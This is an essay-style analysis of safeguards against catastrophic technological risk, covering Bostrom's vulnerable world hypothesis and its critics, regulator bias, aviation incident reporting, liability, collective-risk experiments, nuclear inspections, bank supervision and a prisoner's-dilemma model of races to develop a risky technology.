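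For the same reason, Bostrom expects little from attempts to improve people. Suppose nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon. The number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. If there are a million such people, halving their number prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million. That covers about 0.3 of one tenfold range out of six, so the chance of disaster falls by only about 5 percentage points. With three tenfold ranges instead of six, it would fall by about 10. Bostrom gives a similar estimate of 5 or 10 percent.

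In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom thinks that general protection against devastating technologies would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because they might have only days or hours to react if a scientific journal published a result that anyone could turn into a weapon.

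Such policing is difficult because plotters are rare. If one person in a million wanted mass destruction, a world of 8 billion people would contain about 8,000 of them. A system that detected 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom's officers would usually start by asking for an explanation, so most of these mistakes need not lead to prison. But the system would also miss about 80 plotters, which is far too many if one could cause a catastrophe.

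Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, though Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. Humanity's survival so far can't settle the question, because it doesn't show what technologies not yet invented would do. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable and warned of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. If Hanson is right, the argument for drastic safeguards fails because technology doesn't let reckless people do enough damage to justify them. More modest safeguards could still be worth having against smaller disasters.

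### Regulators are people too

The people who run safeguards make the same mistakes as everyone else. Niclas Berggren's *Time for Behavioral Political Economy?* (2012) examined articles on behavioural economics in leading journals and found that about 95 percent of those recommending a policy did not analyse whether policymakers were rational enough to carry it out. Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton's *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999) found that common biases in judging risk, and local politics, influenced how American officials cleaned up hazardous waste.

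Regulators also have their own interests, and may later want jobs in the industry they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by keeping out competitors.

Despite this objection, a regulator can help without being wiser than the people it regulates, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a developer wrongly judges 20 percent of dangerous projects safe, and a regulator does the same. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 4 percent of dangerous projects. If they rely on the same data and share the same hopes, the figure could be as high as 20 percent, the same as with no regulator.

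A second check also blocks some safe projects. If the developer and the regulator each wrongly reject a safe project 20 percent of the time, again independently, only 64 percent of safe projects go ahead, compared with 80 percent when the developer decides alone. Losing those projects is reasonable when a mistake could kill millions, but not when people could easily reverse the mistake.

Bias among regulators is therefore a reason to choose regulators whose information, income and careers don't depend on the developer. It defeats the argument for stronger safeguards only where such independence is impossible. The hardest case is a government that develops a weapon in secret, as several did in the twentieth century, because it then regulates itself.

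### Is the flaw in humanity or in its rulers?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reject the idea that humanity as a whole creates these dangers. They blame "Agents of Doom", meaning military-industrial complexes, enormous technology companies and powerful states. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes an article in which Kemp traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". In a 2025 Mongabay podcast interview, *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality*, he argued that people lived in small, egalitarian groups for most of their first 300,000 years.

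If he is right, the premise about human nature should instead be about people in power. The argument would still hold, but it would call for different safeguards. Monitoring eight billion citizens would be a poor way to restrain a few governments and companies, especially since, as Cremer and Kemp note, these often control the surveillance. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that better domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking one another and might even make conflicts between them worse.

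Cremer and Kemp want the public to have more say instead, for instance through assemblies of ordinary citizens who study a risk before making recommendations. They argue that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, citing public opposition to using nuclear weapons and support for climate action. They also expect large, varied groups to make better decisions than a few experts. That depends on people's mistakes cancelling out, and Savulescu and Persson argue that they don't when everyone has the same bias.

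The histories of the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet germ weapons and leaded petrol support the claim that small groups made the decisions, but they do not show that the public would have decided differently. Most Americans backed the hydrogen bomb in 1950. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of it.

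Democratic control also does not remove a trap between countries, since voters can fear a rival as much as presidents do. But it can expose risks that leaders impose on others in secret, such as the anthrax factory in Sverdlovsk, which the city's residents would probably have voted against.

### A tyranny that lasts

A safeguard strong enough to stop every individual or every state would also be strong enough to oppress them. Cremer and Kemp call the habit of resorting to emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They note that the United States passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, just 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The nuclear threat also led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting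 for the disaster's severity. This is only weak evidence that the powers cause deaths, because governments that are already failing may use more of them.

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow people to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance his preferred solution, which goes further than he does. But he does write in his summary for policymakers that general protection against weapons anyone can make would require surveillance.

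A worldwide tyranny might last much longer than past ones, some of which fell because foreign armies defeated them or because their subjects could see that people elsewhere lived better. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last a thousand years at 5 percent. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall. These are guesses, but they show why he thought world government too dangerous a remedy. Immanuel Kant similarly proposed a federation of free states in 1795 because he expected a single world monarchy to become a despotism.

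The case for stronger safeguards depends on whether they would remove more risk than they add. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent, but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a permanent tyranny that is equally bad. It would be worth having, because it would remove 6 points of risk and add only 2. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1 percent and surveillance cut it to 0.4 percent, the same system would do more harm than good, because it would remove 0.6 points and still add 2. Nobody knows the actual risks well enough to justify building such a system.

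Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system and leave it mostly unused until they need it. He admits that even an idle system makes oppression more likely, since a future government could switch it on. He also stresses that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. But a government that watches everything to find those acts can use the same system to find dissent just as easily.

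On present evidence, the danger of tyranny is reason enough to reject universal surveillance and a world government with no effective check on it. It is a much weaker objection to narrower safeguards. Bostrom himself proposes one that would be of little use to a dictator, in which a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

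### When precaution blocks its own benefits

Safeguards can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, contradicts itself because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate. A government that keeps a new drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe protects people from side effects, but some patients will die of the disease in the meantime. The principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

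The closure of Germany's nuclear plants shows that the overlooked risks of precautions can be deadly. Hansen and Tickner's review found few proven false alarms, but this is weak evidence against Sunstein's argument, because a precaution against a real danger can still cause more deaths than it prevents.

Sunstein still supported special precautions against catastrophes without waiting for proof, even where nobody can calculate the odds, as long as officials also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. His objection therefore changes how governments should choose safeguards but does not weaken the case for having them.

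The disagreement is sharper over stopping a technology altogether. Bostrom writes that halting all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back especially dangerous lines of research. Cremer and Kemp reply that this leaves humanity to choose between dangerous inventions and intrusive surveillance, when it could ban more of the inventions. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. They also see no convincing proof that humanity needs every new technology to protect itself from natural disasters. Both positions allow bans on particular technologies, and the dispute is about how many the world could enforce.

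### Resilience or restriction?

A society can prepare to withstand and recover from disasters instead of trying to prevent every one. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that this usually works better than prevention when nobody knows which dangers are coming. For example, good hospitals and quick vaccine production help against many pathogens, including those that a rule against one particular pathogen would not cover.

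The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They opposed policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argued that as models become cheaper to build, governments would need ever harsher measures to stop people from building them. Those measures would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They preferred to strengthen the defences that an attacker has to get past. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message no matter who wrote it or which model they used.

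For each danger, their case depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers and whether society would survive the first failures long enough to learn from them. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 was serious, but people could repair the damage. A faster or more capable system might not leave time for repairs. Their objection to concentrated power is sound whatever the speed of progress, but it applies mainly to safeguards that favour a few companies, and outside testing and incident reports need not favour them.

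The psychologist Steven Pinker is more optimistic about people. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that very few people want to cause mass destruction, and that those who do would usually need accomplices who might fail or betray them. He also thought that warnings of catastrophe can cause harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist drove the American nuclear build-up of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion.

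Torres published a detailed critique of Pinker's chapter on existential threats the same year, accusing him of quoting people out of context and misrepresenting their views. For example, Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts sceptical of the danger from AI, although Russell was one of the best-known people warning about it. Mistakes like this are a good reason to distrust Pinker's account of what experts believe, but they do not refute his point about accomplices, which depends on how many people a given weapon requires.

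That number may be falling. In 2017 Pinker bet the astronomer Martin Rees that no biological attack or accident beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties. The outcome of the bet depends on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

Resilience and restriction can also work together. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of killing 10 million people, the expected loss is 200,000 lives. A restriction that halves the probability would save 100,000 lives on average, and so would a vaccine programme that halves the deaths. Doing both would save 150,000. But only prevention could help against a disaster that would leave no survivors.

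## Which safeguards suit which cause?

A safeguard can prevent a disaster only if it acts on the cause. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as intended, but its designers had expected the danger to come from the cabin.

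| Cause | Safeguards that act on it | Where they do little |
|---|---|---|
| A few people want harm | Screening people, limiting access to the means | Trusted people take the risk for ordinary reasons |
| Decision-makers misjudge the risk | Independent estimates, incident reports, rules fixed in advance | They know the risk and gain by taking it |
| The harm falls on others | Liability, compulsory insurance | The damage is more than anyone could pay |
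| Rivals drive each other on | Binding agreements that each side can verify | The danger comes from someone outside the agreement |

### Keeping the means out of reach

Limiting access can save lives without changing what anyone wants. In 1995 Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and many people died by swallowing pesticides. The government banned the most toxic ones that year and another in 1998. In *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka* (2007), David Gunnell and colleagues reported that the suicide rate had halved by 2005 and that trends in unemployment, divorce and alcohol misuse did not seem to explain the fall.

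Someone in a crisis often uses whatever is at hand, but a terrorist can spend years looking for a substitute or a careless supplier. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order had filled the researchers' test orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus. Even if only a few suppliers don't screen their orders, a terrorist needs to find just one of them.

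Screening people has a similar weakness, because it has to work every time. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army laboratory who had passed the army's checks, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Background checks would not have stopped leaded petrol or the *Challenger* launch, because the people in charge were respectable and meant no harm. Tight restrictions on access can even make mistakes more likely, since fewer outsiders can check the work.

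### Learning from near misses

People who misjudge a risk need someone to correct them, and commercial aviation is unusually good at this. The chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board.

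Part of the system began with a crash on December 1, 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their own company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

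The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to collect reports of such incidents. NASA could not punish pilots, so they had less reason to hide their mistakes from it. NASA staff remove names from the reports and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts.

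*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) explains that pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded. This protection therefore suits honest mistakes, but would be useless against someone like Lubitz, who hid his mental illness from his employer.

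Nobody knows how much of the improvement in safety came from incident reports. Arnold Barnett, who calculated the long-term death rates with Jan Reig Torra, also credits better technology, extensive training and the work of government agencies. Passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best. Airlines everywhere can buy similar aircraft, so institutions probably explain some of this gap, although poorer airports and older planes must contribute too.

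Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the FAA. Its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there between helicopters and airplanes, and had not acted on warnings from local controllers. The FAA had also failed to carry out earlier recommendations from the NTSB, which has no power to enforce them.

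A rule fixed in advance is harder to ignore than advice, because people write it before a deadline tempts them to make exceptions. But it works only if the people it restrains can't waive it. In July 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of damage to the O-rings. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived it for every flight up to and including *Challenger*'s last.

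People can also follow a rule without taking the care it was meant to produce. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery in eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when staff began using a safety checklist. Five years later David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, most of them because the province required it. Deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals were already safer, but some of their staff may also have marked items as done without doing the checks.

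### Making the risk-taker pay

Better information does little when the person who has it gains from the risk and other people bear the harm. Liability and compulsory insurance address this by making the risk-taker pay for the harm. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas companies insure against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Small companies could previously escape this cost by going bankrupt. Under the new rule, they did less environmental damage and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

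Texas has many thousands of wells, so an insurer can learn which companies are careless and charge them more. But an insurer would have to guess at the risk of a new technology that had never failed.

Liability without insurance also works badly against errors of judgement. Suppose a company would owe $10 billion after a disaster and could pay it. If its managers think the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, they should be willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent it. If they think the chance is 1 in 100,000, as some NASA managers did about the shuttle, they will spend no more than $100,000. An insurer with its own engineers could correct the mistake by charging a higher premium, but a court can only collect the money after the disaster. Liability also won't deter someone who plans to die in an attack.

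### Shared danger in the laboratory

When many people share a danger, each may leave it to the others to prevent it. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and four colleagues tested this with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the version, that they would all lose it.

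| Risk of loss if the group falls short | What each could expect if all paid €20 | What each could expect if nobody paid | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 percent, refusing to pay was sensible, and at 50 percent it made no difference on average. The groups that failed at 90 percent are harder to excuse, because everyone would have been much better off paying. They came close to the target, which suggests they failed to coordinate rather than ignored the danger.

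The students in Milinski's game could not talk to one another. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar game in Australia in which players proposed targets and announced how much they meant to pay. Nine of ten groups succeeded, although the pledges were not binding. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could send messages, but the messages did not change how the real free riders behaved.

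Talking was enough because everyone knew how much they had to save. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens without that knowledge. The 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Players made non-binding pledges before buying.

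When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none avoided the loss. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, and most players bought fewer than they had promised.

The collapse occurred because uncertainty about the threshold turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, the last player can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 more. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying another €1 chip within that range lowers the risk of that loss by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary earnings, but €2 to the whole group of ten.

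Better science would help only if it became very precise. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same calculation makes an expensive chip worth €0.80 to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip is worth €1.55. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this boundary in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided disaster when the range was 20 or more, and 40 percent did when it was 10.

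A warning may also come too late for a group that has already given up. Hurlstone and colleagues told some groups that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 halfway through the game. Seven of the ten warned groups saved at least $120, the average threshold, compared with three of the ten groups that got no warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the warned groups saved the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player $22.

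People rarely know exactly where a danger begins, and sometimes they don't know how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did worst when they didn't know these probabilities. Negotiators can still agree on a definite limit, but crossing it will not automatically bring disaster, so they have to set a penalty for crossing it.

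### A vote that binds everyone

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule that did not depend on trust. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for another five players if the group took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, later players got nothing. Each time, there was an 80 percent chance of another group, and later players could not reward or punish earlier ones.

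About 68 percent of the players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none survived to the fourth. In another 20 games, everyone had to take the median of the players' five votes, and all 20 pools survived.

If 68 percent of people are willing to take a fair share, the chance that all five players in a random group are willing is about 15 percent. The chance that at least three are, which is enough to win the vote, is about 81 percent. The vote did even better than this because players who knew that nobody could exploit them became more willing to hold back, which raised the share of cooperators to 88 percent.

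To work, the vote had to bind all five players. When it bound only three and the other two could take what they liked, most pools ran out. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, while others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. Groups preserved the pool 17 to 23 percent of the time without a vote and 85 to 88 percent of the time with one, and not knowing the exact limit made little difference.

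These players gave up very little, since nobody in the 2023 version could earn more than a dollar from the pool. The computer also carried out every vote perfectly. A majority that wanted to empty the pool would have won just as easily. Balmford and colleagues also cite an experiment in which elected representatives reduced cooperation. The strongest lesson is that it matters whom a vote binds, because a national vote leaves foreign rivals as free as the two players the vote didn't bind.

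### Agreements that others can check

Agreements between countries need inspectors to help check compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material to make bombs. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers and compare what they find with the country's records. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). It applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw conclusions about 175 of them. The other 15 had older agreements that gave it too little information.

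The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet officials that the Americans had stopped theirs. But biological weapons are harder to inspect for than nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of rare material from large, conspicuous plants, while germs multiply from a tiny sample and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. It was probably right that inspectors would miss a small laboratory, but they would have had a better chance of noticing a programme as large as the Soviet one.

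Nuclear inspectors can also miss things, especially where they don't know to look. Before 1991, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with an additional agreement that lets its inspectors look more widely. By 2024, 137 countries with full safeguards had accepted it, according to a table from Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA. Inspectors could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those countries, but in 61 others they could conclude this only about declared material.

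Inspections also depend on access. In Iran, the IAEA aims to detect within one month if enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing. It could not do this after the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the agency's head said inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but still needed access to the bombed sites and the enriched uranium.

Even a clear warning can fail if nobody enforces the agreement. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear records in 1992, but the country expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

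### Supervisors inside the firm

A government can place its own inspectors inside companies, as Amodei proposes for AI developers. American bank regulators have done this for decades. Their examiners work full-time in the offices of the largest banks, where they can read internal documents and question staff.

Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank near the top of one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference to compare similar banks. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

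Supervisors who spend every day with a bank's staff may come to see things as the bank does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

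Firmer evidence comes from state-chartered banks in the United States, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues, found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. It found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy and a shortage of staff and money seemed to matter more. Banning supervisors from later working at the banks would therefore not have solved the problem.

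Changing who chooses and pays inspectors can make their reports more accurate, at least for factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues describe an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

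The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The researchers could recheck a chimney with a second instrument, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a new technology might cause a catastrophe, so it would be harder to tell whether the technology's inspectors were honest.

### What safeguards cost

Drug approval is one of the best-studied examples of the drawbacks of safeguards. In 1961 doctors realized that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 children, but few were in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The following year Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

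In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year to about 16 after the amendments. He blamed the law and thought patients had lost more than they gained. But Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules, and reported in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law must therefore have caused much of the decline.

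Some of the delay in approving drugs served no purpose. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals saved well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If a safeguard is slow because it has too few staff, hiring more can be better than weakening it.

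Strict rules can also protect established companies. Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the 1962 law badly damaged research at small drug companies, while large ones gained from fewer competitors. In Texas, the shift to larger oil companies was an improvement because they were more careful. A similar shift would be a worse outcome where a few large companies are the main danger.

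Dangerous work can also move abroad. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico because American rules did not allow the procedure. *Exporting Pollution* (2021), by Itzhak Ben-David and three colleagues, found that companies from countries with strict climate policies moved some of their emissions to countries with weaker ones. Their total emissions still fell, so the policies had some effect. If a danger can spread from anywhere, moving the work might not reduce the risk.

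### When only one rival is careful

Whether a safeguard is worth adopting can depend on who else adopts it. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm to country A. A safeguard would halve the risk, reducing A's expected harm by 50 units, but the resulting delay would do 30 units of harm. A would therefore be 20 units better off adopting it.

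Now suppose that country B is developing the same technology, and that each country wins the race half the time. Only the winner's technology can cause the disaster, in which each country would lose 10,000 units. If only A adopts the safeguard, the risk is 0.5 percent when A wins and 1 percent when B wins, or 0.75 percent on average. The safeguard now reduces A's expected loss by only 25 units, but A still loses 30 from the delay, so the safeguard is no longer worthwhile for A. B's expected loss also falls by 25 units, and B gives up nothing.

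| | B adopts the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | 20, 20 | −5, 25 |
| A does not | 25, −5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both countries know the safeguard is a good one. Better risk estimates or a search for bad actors would not change the payoffs.

The result depends on the assumptions. If A lost nothing from the delay when B won, its average loss from the delay would be 15 units, and A would gain 10 by acting alone. But if the safeguard slowed A so much that B won 80 percent of the time, A would save only 10 units. The table also leaves out the prize for winning, which would increase the loss from slowing down.

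A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose a country that adopts the safeguard restricts trade with one that doesn't, and the country outside loses 10 units. If A adopts the safeguard, B would then get 15 instead of 25 by staying out, so it would do better to join and get 20. Barrett and Dannenberg explain the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions in the same way. But if B stays out anyway, A still loses 5 by adopting the safeguard, so each country needs good evidence that the other will join.
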